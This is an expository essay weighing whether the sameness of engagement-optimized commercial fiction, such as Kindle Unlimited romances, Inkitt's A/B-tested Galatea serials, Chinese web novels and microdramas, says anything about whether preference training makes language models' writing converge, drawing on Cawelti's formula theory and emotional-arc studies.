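# Engagement-optimized formula fiction as evidence about AI preference training

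## What is the argument from formula fiction to AI training?

Formula fiction is commercial storytelling, such as romances, westerns and detective novels, in which many works share a plot outline, character types and a promised feeling. Publishers have always tracked what sells, and some now also track what readers do on each page. The companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also work from measured approval. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to write more answers of the preferred kind. Some writers think the sameness of romance novels read on phones shows what similar pressure will do to a model's prose, and perhaps its personality.

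Inkitt, a genre-fiction company, is a good example of the publishing side. Anyone can post a novel on its free site. According to Books+Publishing (2024), Inkitt's algorithms pick out the work with the most commercial potential. The company sells that work on an app called Galatea, where it keeps editing the text. AI Sidequest's *Issue #54*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's *The AI Romance Factory* (2025), describes A/B tests on plots, in which different readers get different versions. If readers lose interest at a certain page, Inkitt changes the text, sometimes hundreds of times, so in effect it keeps the chapters that people finish.

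ChatGPT's users have faced a comparable choice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows a screenshot of two ChatGPT answers to the same request, placed side by side for the user to choose between. The answers are very similar, and Lambert uses them to illustrate how noisy such data is. Training on choices like this makes a model produce more answers that resemble the ones users picked.

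Getting from the app to the chatbot takes four premises:

1. Publishers and platforms select fiction on measured approval, such as sales, pages read or chapters unlocked.
2. Fiction under this selection has converged, meaning that works have become more alike.
3. The selection caused the convergence.
4. AI training on human preferences shares the features of the fiction market that did the causing.

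The conclusion is that preference-trained models will converge too. The argument needs all four premises, and they can fail in different ways. If novels became similar because publishers needed them quickly and cheaply, their similarity is little evidence of how raters affect a chatbot. If approval-driven fiction has not converged, it would be evidence against the conclusion, because a large industry would have sought approval for decades while its fiction stayed varied.

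The last premise is probably the weakest. A bookshop can stock ten formulas and let each reader choose, whereas a developer typically pools many people's choices to train one model for everybody. That could make the pressure toward sameness stronger in AI than in publishing. But a model can also write a western for one user and a sonnet for the next, which no single novel can do. The premise also covers only part of AI training. Lambert explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against, so the argument applies much more to tone, style and storytelling than to arithmetic.

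### What a formula is

The standard general theory of popular story formulas comes from the American literary scholar John Cawelti's 1976 book, *Adventure, Mystery, and Romance*. In its first chapter, *The Study of Literary Formulas*, he defines a formula as a structure of narrative or dramatic conventions found in a very large number of works.

The definition joins two older meanings of "formula". One is a stock way of describing a particular thing or person, such as Homer's swift-footed Achilles or the eccentric detective with a gift for analysis. These stock figures belong to a particular time and place. The other is a type of plot, such as the one in which boy meets girl, they misunderstand each other, and boy gets girl. Cawelti calls plots like this archetypes because they appear in many cultures over long periods. A formula puts the local material into the widespread plot. To write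 a western, an author needs an exciting adventure as well as cowboys, outlaws, saloons and frontier forts. The local material matters because the audience must already be able to see the hero as heroic, and Cawelti suggests this is why so few adventure stories are about plumbers.

A trope is a single reusable element, such as enemies becoming lovers. A formula is larger than a trope and also includes the feeling the reader expects to have by the end.

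*Romance Once and Future Queen* (Cawelti, 1978) describes how romances fit interchangeable parts into a standard plot. The story usually begins when something thrusts the heroine into a new situation, and she meets an older, richer, apparently arrogant man. The two are obviously suited, but suspicions and mysteries keep them apart through the whole middle of the book until they declare their love. A diagram printed with the essay shows the parts that can be swapped. The heroine may become a governess or take a South Sea cruise, and the hero may be a contemptuous cavalry officer or a bereaved widower. In one branch, she discovers that insanity runs in her family, and then it turns out that she is adopted. Every branch ends with the couple living happily ever after.

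Cawelti's account of why readers like formulas makes it harder to read that diagram as an indictment. He argues that familiar forms give readers satisfaction and a sense of security, and that readers who know a form can follow a new example in finer detail. He borrows the critic Robert Warshow's idea that audiences of such works welcome originality only when it intensifies the experience they came for without fundamentally changing it. His best example is Hitchcock's film *Frenzy*. Its hero, jailed for murders he did not commit, escapes to kill the real murderer, and just before the end the evidence makes him look guilty again. On Cawelti's reading, the moment is almost unbearable because the audience is certain that this kind of story ends well, and the suspense would be weaker without that certainty.

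So a formula can be a promise to readers, which a romance breaks if it kills off the couple on the last page. Readers who pay for a happy ending and get it have no complaint, so the worry about language models must be that they give a formula to people who did not ask for one, or the same formula to people who asked for different things. In Cawelti's account, formulas can also change more than the word "formula" suggests. A work that adds nothing new bores its audience, and an addition that catches on can start a new formula, as Dashiell Hammett's novels did for the hard-boiled detective story.

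Cawelti describes the history of formulas as a kind of cultural evolution in which the ones that audiences select survive, which sounds like the causal premise. He has some evidence for this, since left-wing critics and novelists of the 1930s tried hard to establish stories about union leaders and no formula took hold. But he is wary of the tautology that books succeed because the public likes them, and he admits that nobody yet knows why audiences pick one formula over another.

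### Three claims about sameness

People who complain that popular fiction is "all the same" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is that a single work is conventional, meaning that it closely follows the established pattern of its kind. A critic who has already worked out that pattern from other books needs only one book to test this.

A second claim is about how alike the works in a set are. Testing it requires comparing many works from a fairly chosen sample, since a hundred romances will look alike partly because they all come from one genre. Works can also be conventional without being similar, or similar without being conventional. Ten novels that are each a textbook example of a different genre are all conventional but not much alike, while ten imitations of *Finnegans Wake* would resemble one another without following any established formula.

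Convergence is the claim that similarity rises, either over time or as optimization gets stronger. The argument needs this claim, which is also the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires the same measurement at two or more dates, or at two levels of selection pressure, on samples with a comparable mix of works. Otherwise, a change in the mix can easily be mistaken for convergence. Suppose two romances score 0.6 on some scale of likeness, two thrillers also score 0.6, and a romance and a thriller score 0.2. If half the books on the market are romances and half are thrillers, two books picked at random will average 0.4. If romances grow to 90 per cent of the market, the average rises to about 0.53, even though no one has written a more formulaic book than before.

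Something like this may have happened in the 1970s. According to Cawelti, US sales of Harlequin, a paperback line devoted entirely to romance, rose from 14,000 in 1966 to 50 million in 1976. The increase shows that one formula won a much larger audience, but not whether the novels grew more alike over those ten years.

Even a clean measurement of convergence would not show what caused it. The best evidence about the cause would be a comparison in which the strength of approval-based selection varies and little else does.

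### How preference training works

That comparison is easier to arrange for language models than for publishing, because developers apply the selection at a known stage. They start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which can continue a story or a recipe but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses these marks to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people would probably choose. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

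This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Both are forms of preference optimization.

The method is attractive because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Its drawback, as Lambert stresses, is that it compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with any bias from the design of the rating screen. A fiction app's retention figure has the same limitation, since it records that someone read on but not whether the cause was the plot, affection for the heroine or time to fill. An important difference is that a rater sees both answers and judges between them, while a reader in an A/B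 test sees one version and continues or stops.

Lambert's lecture includes two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written in February 2025 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models from rival companies, in response to the same request. Lambert uses them to ask which is better, but they also happen to be similar. Both are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish", put the fish in a bowl, and call it "bright and bold". This suggests that the two models write alike, though a single pair is very little evidence. It is almost no evidence that preference training made them more alike, because "bold" is a natural rhyme for "gold" and the two base models might have written the same line before that training. A proper test would collect many poems from each base model and its preference-trained successor, using the same requests, and check whether the successors' poems are more alike.

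### Other explanations for formula

Formula fiction is much older than the engagement metric, the behavioural measure of attention that an app like Galatea relies on. The New York publisher Erastus Beadle launched his dime novels in 1860 and sold nearly five million copies in five years. The historian Henry Nash Smith, in a passage reprinted alongside Cawelti's 1978 essay, credits Beadle's editor, Orville Victor, with perfecting formulas that any number of writers could use and altering them as demand changed. To judge that demand, Victor had sales figures and what Smith calls an "almost seismographic intuition" of popular taste. Reader tracking therefore cannot have created formula fiction. At most it has intensified the use of formulas, and at least four other causes could have produced them in the first place.

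Speed is the most obvious of them. Many of Victor's writers could produce a thousand words an hour for twelve hours straight, and one, Prentiss Ingraham, wrote more than 600 novels. Cawelti makes the same point about the twentieth century, noting that an author who has mastered a formula does not have to agonize over each artistic decision and that the thriller writer John Creasey published some five hundred books. If speed is the main cause, writing should be most formulaic where writers are most hurried, whether or not anyone is measuring readers' responses. This explanation does not apply well to AI, because a language model does not save a week's work by choosing the obvious plot.

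Publishers also want to limit their financial risk, so they prefer fiction similar to what has already sold, according to EBSCO's reference entry on genre literature. Cawelti had heard that any paperback western could be relied on to make at least a small profit, while many serious novels lost money. This caution would create a difference between what authors submit and what publishers accept, and it should weaken where self-publishing means a failed book loses little money.

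Even without a publisher's involvement, every hit attracts imitators who hope to share its audience. Jockers observes in *The Seductive Allure of Generative AI for Storytelling* that literary agents still see waves of submissions imitating last year's hits. Imitation should produce clusters of similar books around recent hits, and the clusters should move when the next hit arrives.

Risk aversion and imitation are hard to separate from approval as explanations for sameness, because both already use approval as a guide. A publisher who repeats what sold is responding to readers, only slowly and indirectly. Simply comparing approval-driven fiction with other fiction therefore will not settle the causal premise. It is more useful to ask whether finer measurement and stronger selection make fiction more alike than ordinary caution and copying would.

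Imitation also has a direct counterpart in AI. Matthew Jockers, who with Jodie Archer searched thousands of novels for the patterns of bestsellers, finds AI-generated fiction "competent but hollow", with every emotional beat arriving on time. He attributes this to the text that models learn from. Published fiction already reflects markets and readers' expectations, and a model that learns its patterns will recombine them. If this fully explains the formula, a base model should be about as formulaic as the same model after preference training, and the raters' preferences are not the cause. Jockers relies on his own experiments with finished systems and does not compare the two stages, so his essay does not test this explanation.

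The remaining explanation is that stories everywhere have something in common. Aristotle described recurrent plot patterns more than two thousand years ago, and Cawelti's archetypes are by definition not limited to one market. Such patterns would appear in folk tales and commercial failures as well as in bestsellers, and they would not become more common when a company began counting pages. Anyone attributing a pattern to readers or raters therefore needs to look for it first in stories that neither group selected.

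## How do fiction businesses measure readers and change stories in response?

The argument's first premise, that businesses select fiction based on measured approval, is the easiest to check because several companies disclose what they measure and base authors' pay on it. Some count only copies sold, while others track the page where a reader stopped reading. Most use the data to choose what to publish next, and a few rewrite stories already on sale.

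Early in the twentieth century, the American book packager Edward Stratemeyer, whose syndicate later produced the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew, gave freelance writers a plot outline and a flat fee and published their novels under invented names. He often launched a series with several volumes at once and continued it only if they sold, but the formula was in the outline before any sales came in. In the 1970s the romance publisher Harlequin added market research, surveying its readers much as a soap company would. Its editors give authors guidelines for each line of books, covering length, setting and how explicit the love scenes can be. Surveys are slow and record what readers remember liking, while subscription services and apps can record what readers do.

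### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's subscription library, which the company's help pages now also call Kindle+. Subscribers pay a monthly fee and read as much as they like, so there is no sale from which to pay the author. Instead, as Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* explains, the company sets aside a fund each month and divides it according to pages read, using a standardized page. A page counts only the first time a given subscriber reads it. The rule comes to

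author's income = fund × (author's pages read ÷ all authors' pages read).

The rate per page is the fund divided by all pages read. Amazon reports $67.0 million in author earnings for June 2026 but no page rate, so this example uses June 2025. For that month, Written Word Media, a book-marketing company, lists a fund of $58.1 million and a US rate of $0.004303. Dividing the fund by that rate gives about 13.5 billion pages, but this is a rough estimate because the fund is global and rates vary by country.

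Suppose 1,000 subscribers read a 300-page romance to the end that month. The author earns about $1,291, for 300,000 pages at $0.004303 each. If all of them stop at page 100, the author earns $430. If they all finish and 600 also read a sequel of the same length, the sequel adds $775.

Amazon used to pay the same amount for each borrowed book, so a 30-page story could earn as much as a 600-page novel. *KDP Fund Nudges Up Again* (Cader, 2014) reports that the payment was $1.39 in November 2014. In July 2015, Amazon began paying by the number of pages read. That month, a 30-page story read to the end earned 17 cents, and a 600-page novel earned $3.47. Amazon's announcement, reproduced by BroadwayWorld, said the company made the change because authors wanted payment to reflect a book's length and how much of it people read.

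Authors can earn more under this rule by writing longer books, as long as readers don't quit. A series helps because subscribers pay nothing extra for the next volume, and a cliffhanger gives them a reason to start it right away. Publishing quickly also helps, since devoted readers soon finish everything an author has written. Generative AI has made quick publishing easier, although *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that books with substantial AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue.

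Written Word Media surveyed more than 3,000 readers for *How Do Kindle Unlimited Subscribers Behave In 2023* (2023) and found that 73 per cent of subscribers read more than five books a month, compared with 52 per cent of other readers. Romance was the main genre for 35 per cent of subscribers and 25 per cent of the others. The company polled its own audience, so these figures may not hold for readers in general. But if the service attracts romance readers, it could shift the mix of genres on the market, and that shift is easily mistaken for convergence.

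Authors get fairly coarse feedback. Amazon's report shows pages read for each title, marketplace and format, but not for each chapter, so an author can see that the second book in a series is doing much worse than the first but has to guess why. Authors who enrol an ebook also agree not to sell it digitally anywhere else, so many of them depend on pages read for much of their income.

Some self-publishers found ways to raise their count of pages read without writing anything people wanted to read. In one practice, called book stuffing, they filled the back of a new romance with several old ones. For a time, Amazon's software recorded the furthest point a reader had reached instead of each page viewed, so a link at the front that jumped to a bonus story at the back could register the whole file as read. Amazon capped payment at 3,000 pages per title. At the early 2016 rate of about $0.0048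 per page, one tap on the link could earn the author $14.40, more than the subscriber's $9.99 monthly fee. Amazon later restricted bonus material, and it now forbids authors to reward subscribers for reading, including with gift certificates, contest entries or extra content. Stuffed books did very well on pages read, which is a reason not to equate that metric with reader approval.

The library has more than four million titles, so authors also need to tell readers quickly what kind of story they are offering. Many do it by naming the trope. NPR (2025) reported that Erika Veurink wore a baseball cap that read "road trip romance" to the launch party for her first novella, *Exit Lane*. According to jamesg9802's *Judging a Book by it's Cover*, a hobbyist's analysis of web fiction, serial writers on the web often put the genre in the title or description. These labels help readers find the formula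 they want and let authors see which formulas are selling. They may also exaggerate how alike the books are, because two road-trip romances can have very little in common besides the label.

### Inkitt and Galatea

Inkitt, the company behind the Galatea app, collects much more detailed data than Amazon gives its authors. It tracks how long readers stay on a page, where they stop reading and which sections excite them most, according to Dataconomy (2024). Its founder, Ali Albazaz, wanted to base publishing decisions on readers' behaviour instead of "the gut feeling of acquisition editors", according to *Why Authors Trust Inkitt*, a promotional article in Writer's Digest.

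Vauhini Vara's April 2025 report for Bloomberg follows one novel from its free release to its video adaptation. Manjari Sharma, a recent graduate in Lucknow, India, had written very little before the pandemic. During lockdown she began a romance about an insecure American high-school student and the football player who bullies her and eventually falls in love with her. She posted it free on Inkitt and on Wattpad, another story-sharing site, where it drew a large audience, and Inkitt moved it to Galatea as *Keily*. In early 2024 Inkitt decided it wanted a series. Sharma recalls that she could either write the sequels herself within a few weeks or have Inkitt hire a ghostwriter. She chose the ghostwriter. Some readers were disappointed, and one complained that a sequel had "a different vibe completely". Inkitt then turned *Keily* into a video series of 49 episodes, each at most a couple of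 minutes long.

The readership data showed that people liked a particular premise and pair of characters. It evidently did not fully show why, since the sequels were still hard to write.

It is hard to judge how well Inkitt picks hits, because the figures come from the company. Inkitt claims that one of every two authors published on Galatea becomes a bestseller, but Publishers Weekly, quoted by Books+Publishing, noted that it does not say how it defines a bestseller. *Inkitt Raises $37 Million In Series C* (Cader, 2024) is openly sceptical of the company's claim to be the eleventh best-selling publisher in the world. Even an accurate hit rate of one in two would be hard to interpret, since Galatea mostly takes stories that have already found an audience on Inkitt's free site, and Inkitt then promotes them.

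Galatea also uses data to revise the chosen books, through the A/B tests that AI Sidequest described. Small improvements compound over a long serial. If 98 per cent of readers continue at each of fifty chapter breaks, about 36 per cent reach the end. If 99 per cent continue, about 60 per cent do. A company that charges for access therefore has good reason to keep adjusting the weakest chapter, even when each adjustment gains very little.

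A test of this kind compares two versions of the same novel, and the winning version need not be the one that resembles other novels. Any convergence depends on which changes the editors try. At Inkitt, they increasingly try changes generated by a language model. Albazaz told Vara that staff are "heavily using AI to iterate on the stories", and the company uses it to propose plot developments as well as to copyedit. One head of editorial and five "story intelligence analysts", helped by freelancers, oversee titles from about 400 authors.

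This makes Galatea a poor test of what readers' approval does by itself. If its novels have grown more alike, the cause could be the readers, but it could equally be six people with the same editorial habits, or a language model that offers similar twists for every book.

An author's response to reader data can make a story more predictable. Varytale, a small interactive fiction site, gave authors readers' scores for individual passages. *Varytale Analytics* (Short, 2012) describes one passage that scored unexpectedly badly. It did not seem worse written than the others, but it made a character whom readers otherwise liked look less friendly and more mean-spirited. Short considered deepening the moment to fit his personality, but cut it instead. Either revision might have solved the problem, but cutting is quicker and leaves a character who behaves more as readers expect. An author who made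 the same choice hundreds of times could end up with a very smooth and conventional novel, although one deletion on a small site only illustrates how that might happen.

### A study of 6,561 web novelists

Much better data comes from China, where online literature had 537 million users in 2023. *Learning in Creative Tasks* (Zhong, 2024) uses confidential records from one of the country's largest web-novel platforms, covering 57,206 books by 6,561 authors between 2005 and 2022. Every author in the sample had at least 1,000 followers, so the results describe relatively successful writers.

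The platform sells novels by the chapter. The first 20 to 30 chapters are usually free, after which readers pay 0.03 yuan per thousand characters, and the platform keeps half. Follower counts, reviews and clicks on free chapters are public. Authors can also test an idea before writing it by posting a "preview", little more than a title and a premise, and seeing how many people follow it. In a separate set of 92,681 titles that Zhong collected from the public site, about one in five was a preview.

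To test whether authors improve with practice, Zhong measures a book's quality by dividing the number of clicks on its tenth paid chapter by the number on its first free chapter. Follower counts would not work because authors gain followers over time even if they don't improve. The ratio averages 0.13. Authors with more than 5,000 followers get about three times as many clicks on their first chapters as other authors, but their average ratio is only slightly higher, at 0.14. This suggests that readers do not keep paying for a dull book out of loyalty to its author.

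The main analysis compares each author's books with the same author's other books. It relates the logarithm of the retention ratio to the logarithm of the number of characters the author had already written, adjusting for the book's length, genre and month of publication. The coefficient is 0.0455, which Zhong translates into a 7.6 per cent gain after five million characters. Five million characters is nearly six times the length of *The Count of Monte Cristo* in Chinese, yet a 7.6 per cent gain would raise a ratio of 0.13 only to about 0.14.

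Authors whose first books were in the bottom quarter for retention improved by 16.1 per cent over the same amount of writing. The next quarter improved by 7.4 per cent, and the top quarter did not improve. Practice in general also mattered more than practice in one genre. Specializing helped authors persuade readers to buy a first paid chapter but did not significantly help keep them reading.

Zhong then tests a rival explanation, that authors were learning what the market wanted and supplying it. The test uses 377 "superstar" books, each in the top 1 per cent of its broad genre for followers in a given quarter. Authors describe their books with up to five keywords, such as "detective mystery thriller" or "horror". If authors chase hits, a superstar's keywords should become more common among new books in the same genre after it appears. Zhong tracked how often the keywords were used from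 a year before each superstar appeared to a year after, and their frequency stayed flat.

This is surprising, given the waves of imitation that literary agents report. It counts against the simplest account of convergence, in which thousands of authors see what is popular and rush to copy it. But keywords are a crude way to detect copying. Authors could borrow a superstar's opening humiliation, secret inheritance and chapter-end reversals and still tag their books "romance" and "historical", as they would have anyway. The test would also miss imitation that took more than a year to appear or that spread to other genres.

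The study shows that authors got better at holding readers, but Zhong never compares the texts, so it doesn't show whether the authors were becoming more alike. Zhong interprets better retention as better quality, which is plausible. But an author who only learned to put a cliffhanger just before the first paid chapter would also retain more readers, and if most authors learned to do this, their books would share one more convention. Authors might equally have improved retention by learning to write better dialogue, each in their own way.

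### Microdramas

Microdramas, which are scripted serials shot vertically for phones, apply the chapter-by-chapter paywall to video. ChinaFile's *Exporting the Micro-Drama Machine* (2026) describes episodes of sixty to ninety seconds that end on a reversal, such as a janitor turning out to be the richest man in the country. The viewer has to unlock another episode to find out what happens next.

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining microdrama* that a single title often runs past 60 episodes. The first handful are free, and after that viewers pay with virtual coins, subscribe or watch advertisements. Sixty ninety-second episodes last an hour and a half, about as long as a feature film. A film-maker has to persuade each viewer to buy one ticket, while the maker of a pay-per-episode microdrama may have to persuade the same viewer to pay fifty times, once every ninety seconds. The need to keep selling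 the next episode probably affects the plots.

According to ChinaFile, microdramas generated about $14 billion in 2025 and should pass $16.5 billion in 2026, helped by AI production and expansion abroad. In *Why micro dramas exploded in China* (Crosby, 2026), the head of an industry alliance puts the 2025 figure for China at $13.8 billion, nearly twice the country's cinema box office. The United States is the largest foreign market, at $1.5 billion. *Microdramas boom in a shrinking Hollywood as studios chase a TikTok audience* (Chmielewski, Ross and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a Los Angeles studio owner who had expected to rent out a converted furniture warehouse for the occasional music video. Microdramas filled it, and the owner now runs three facilities.

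There is less public evidence about how companies use data to choose plots. The clearest cases are adaptations of stories that were already popular as text, like *Keily*. In October 2026 the microdrama app ReelShort agreed to adapt three fan favourites from Wattpad, according to Redbeanime's *Wattpad and ReelShort Team Up to Turn Fan-Favorite Stories into Vertical Dramas* (2026). Harlequin has also made a deal for AI-generated microdramas, apparently without asking its authors, as Literary Hub's *Dear Harlequin* complains. Viewers thus select again among premises that readers have already chosen. This should favour stories that work in both formats, and probably disfavours those that depend on a narrator's voice or on slow changes of mind, which are hard to film in ninety seconds.

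It is unclear whether microdramas make money because of their plots. Livingstone (2026), in *Microdrama Is a Monetisation Problem, Not a Content Fad*, advises streaming companies to learn from the format's pricing, paywall placement, advertising and delivery rather than its scripts. If this is right, a microdrama's revenue reflects where the producer started charging more than it reflects viewers' taste for secret heiresses. Someone using these serials as evidence about audience preferences would want comparisons that vary the story and the sales method separately.

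### The missing measurement

All these businesses select strongly on engagement, some of them every few pages, so the first premise is well supported. Amazon counts pages read, Inkitt looks for the point where readers leave, and the Chinese platform records clicks on each chapter. These data provide almost no evidence about the second premise, that the fiction has converged, because they don't measure whether this year's books resemble one another more than last year's did.

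The data needed for an answer probably exist. Amazon changed its payment rule on July 1, 2015, so a researcher could compare how similar enrolled novels in each genre were to one another before and after that date, using novels outside the programme as a control. Inkitt could compare the manuscripts authors uploaded with the versions produced by hundreds of edits. If the edited versions resembled one another more than the originals did, that would be direct evidence of convergence under optimization, although researchers would still need to separate the readers' influence from the language model's.

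## Do successful stories share the same plot shapes?

To find out whether popular stories have grown more alike, researchers must measure their similarity. Comparing thousands of plots by hand would take too long, so many have compared emotional arcs instead. An emotional arc is the rise and fall of positive and negative feeling over the course of a story, which researchers usually estimate from its words. According to *SentimentArcs* (2021), the novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed the idea shortly after the Second World War for a thesis at the University of Chicago. The thesis failed, but Vonnegut kept drawing stories as lines between good and ill fortune, and thought computers could work with such simple shapes.

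### How to compute an emotional arc

A program splits the text into segments, looks up each word in a list of happiness scores, and averages the scores in each segment. It then smooths the averages so that one gloomy sentence doesn't dominate, and compares the resulting curves.

Suppose the list runs from 1 (miserable) to 9 (joyful) and gives "wedding" 8, "lovely" 8 and "wept" 2. A segment in which only those three words have scores averages 6. Here are three very short stories of six segments each, with invented scores:

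| Story | Segment scores | Smoothed | Minus the story's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 5, 2, 2, 5, 8 | 5, 3, 3, 5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| B | 9, 6, 3, 3, 6, 9 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 |

Smoothing means averaging each run of three neighbouring segments, which turns six scores into four. Subtracting the story's average removes differences in overall mood, such as between a cheerful book and a sad one, and leaves only the shape. The distance between two stories is the average gap between their final curves, ignoring sign. For A and C it is (2.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 1.25. For A and B it is 0, even though A might be a romance with a misunderstanding in the middle and B a shipwreck followed by a rescue.

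### Six shapes in 1,327 books

*The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, by Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), is the best-known use of this method. They took 1,327 books, mostly fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mainly out-of-copyright works. Each book had between 20,000 and 100,000 words and more than 40 downloads. They slid a 10,000-word window along each text and scored the words inside it. The window was this long because word lists are unreliable on short passages and usually do worse than random guessing on single sentences. Windows of this length miss brief moments, such as a kiss between Harry Potter and Ginny Weasley, and in the shortest books each window covers half the text.

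They then looked for common shapes in three ways. Singular value decomposition finds a few basic curves that can be combined in different amounts to approximate all the others. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges similar books into groups. A self-organizing map, a simple kind of neural network, places similar arcs near each other on a grid. Reagan and colleagues saw broad support for the same six shapes across the three methods. The figures below come from the first method and appear in Reagan's dissertation, *Towards a Science of Human Stories* (2017), which reprints the paper.

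| Shape | Movement | Share of books | Median downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | 10.0% | 80 |
| Tragedy | fall | 30.7% | 83 |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | 11.2% | 76 |
| Icarus | rise, fall | 12.9% | 97 |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | 5.5% | 89 |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 10.5% | 94 |

The six shapes are every pattern a curve can make with no more than two turns, so the result means that a heavily smoothed curve of a novel usually has few big turns. It doesn't prove that fiction runs on six formulas. Random walks, lines that wander up and down by chance, also break down into a slope, a single bend and a double bend. Reagan and colleagues compared the real books with copies whose words they had shuffled, and the shuffled copies had only 45 per cent as much variation in their arcs. This shows that the arcs of real books reflect the order of their words, but not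 that the shapes are special to stories, since any text whose mood drifts gradually might produce them.

An earlier draft of the paper gives a reason to suspect this. In it, Reagan and colleagues found the same six shapes in a set of 1,737 books, even though their filter had let in a good deal of non-fiction. One of the five books closest to "man in a hole" was Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, and the best match for "Icarus" was *The Yoga Sutras of Patanjali*. Shapes that also fit works of philosophy are too general to be what people mean by a formula.

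The link to success is also weak, because the ranking of arcs depends on the sample. Reagan and colleagues conclude that some arcs enjoy greater success, with the highest median, 105.5 downloads, going to books that follow two "man in a hole" arcs in a row. A single "man in a hole" arc had the second-highest median in the draft and the lowest in the published version. *The Data Science of Hollywood* (2018) found that films with this arc did best at the box office. A shape with strong general appeal should not move from near the top of the ranking to the bottom when the books change.

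Even a stable ranking would not show that approval made stories more alike. The study does not compare earlier books with later ones, so it cannot detect a rise in similarity. The downloads come from present-day readers, who cannot have influenced a Victorian novelist's plot. Reagan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with minimums of 10, 20 and 80 downloads and found much the same shapes, which suggests that the shapes are not particular to popular books.

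### What word lists and smoothing get wrong

Before that paper appeared, critics had questioned the arcs drawn by Syuzhet, a free program by the literary scholar Matthew Jockers. In 2015 the digital-humanities scholar Annie Swafford objected that Syuzhet's smoothing could add rises and falls that were not in the novel. The program used a Fourier filter, which rebuilds a curve from a few repeating waves. A repeating wave has to finish where it started, so the filter could bend the end of a tragedy back up towards its happy opening. Jockers defended the method at first, but later adopted a cosine filter that does not force the two ends to meet.

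The choice of filter still matters. Elkins and Chun (2019), in *Can Sentiment Analysis Reveal Structure in a "Plotless" Novel?*, drew the arc of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* using several smoothing methods and two word lists. The curves had the same main peaks and valleys but differed at the opening. A simple moving average with a window of 10 per cent of the book also gives no values for the first and last 5 per cent, which in a romance may include the declaration of love.

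Word lists can also misread emotion. A basic list scores "not happy" as happy and scores ironic remarks by their literal meaning. Novelists also convey feeling without using emotional words. Kim and Klinger (2018), in *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies*, mention the judge in Kafka's *The Trial* who reveals K.'s fate by refusing a handshake. A word list might well count "handshake" as pleasant.

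Jockers accepts that the word list is a "fairly blunt instrument" but argues that it becomes powerful at scale, because patterns emerge from the noise over thousands of books. This works for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not for errors that a whole genre shares. Cosy detective stories are full of words like "murder" and "body", so a program could score them all as miserable, and as similar to one another, even though their readers find them pleasant to read.

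*To the Lighthouse* is also a difficult case for using arcs to detect formula. Critics often describe it as having almost no plot, and Woolf wanted to break from convention, yet Elkins and Chun found a fairly strong arc in it, similar to those in the earlier studies. A novel can evidently have a familiar emotional arc without being conventional in other ways.

### *The Bestseller Code*

In their 2016 book, *The Bestseller Code*, Jockers and Jodie Archer, a former publisher, describe how they trained programs to tell bestsellers from other novels. They measured some 2,800 features of theme, emotional arc, style and character in nearly 5,000 novels, about 500 of which had been *New York Times* bestsellers. The programs were right about 80 per cent of the time. Jockers recalls that some arcs were more common in commercially successful novels than in fiction as a whole.

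An accuracy of 80 per cent means that, given 50 bestsellers and 50 other novels, the model would identify about 40 of each correctly. But hardly any of the manuscripts a publisher receives will become bestsellers. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 will. The model would pick 40 of those 50, but it would also wrongly pick 20 per cent of the other 9,950, which is 1,990 manuscripts. Only about 2 per cent of its choices would be bestsellers. That is still four times better than choosing at random, so the model could be useful.

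The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how alike the bestsellers are. A classifier only needs some average differences between the two groups. If bestsellers tended to have shorter sentences and plainer dialogue, a program could learn to recognize them even if their plots had nothing in common. Some of the differences might come from professional editing or publishers' tastes rather than readers'. Because the model pools novels from many years, it doesn't show whether later bestsellers resemble one another more than earlier ones did.

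Jockers says the work was always meant to describe novels, not to tell people how to write them, but that descriptions tend to become instructions in the marketplace. If enough authors and editors followed the book's findings, novels could become more alike, a change the original study did not measure.

### Movement instead of shape

Other researchers have looked at how much a story moves instead of sorting it into a shape. Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg (2021), in *How quantifying the shape of stories predicts their success*, convert each word into 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words of related meaning. Averaging these over a chunk of text gives a point in a 300-dimensional space, and the whole text becomes a path from point to point. They measure three properties of the path:

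- Speed is the average distance between one chunk and the next. A script that cuts from a bakery to a submarine moves faster than one that stays in the bakery.
- Volume is the amount of ground covered, measured by the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the points.
- Circuitousness is the length of the actual path divided by the length of the shortest path that visits the same points, with the same start and end.

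For example, if the points lie on a straight line and a story visits them in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, its path is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 units long. The shortest path from 0 to 4 through the same points is 4 units long, so the story's circuitousness is 8 / 4 = 2.

Toubia and colleagues compared these measures with viewers' ratings of 4,118 films and 12,336 television episodes on IMDb, which uses a ten-point scale. They adjusted for genre, year, topic and other features. Faster stories had higher ratings, but the difference was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in speed, roughly the gap between an average film and one faster than five-sixths of films, was associated with 0.048 extra points for films and 0.072 for television. Volume was unrelated to film ratings and associated with slightly lower ratings for television episodes. Among 29,300 academic papers, a one-standard-deviation increase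 in speed was associated with about 12 per cent fewer citations.

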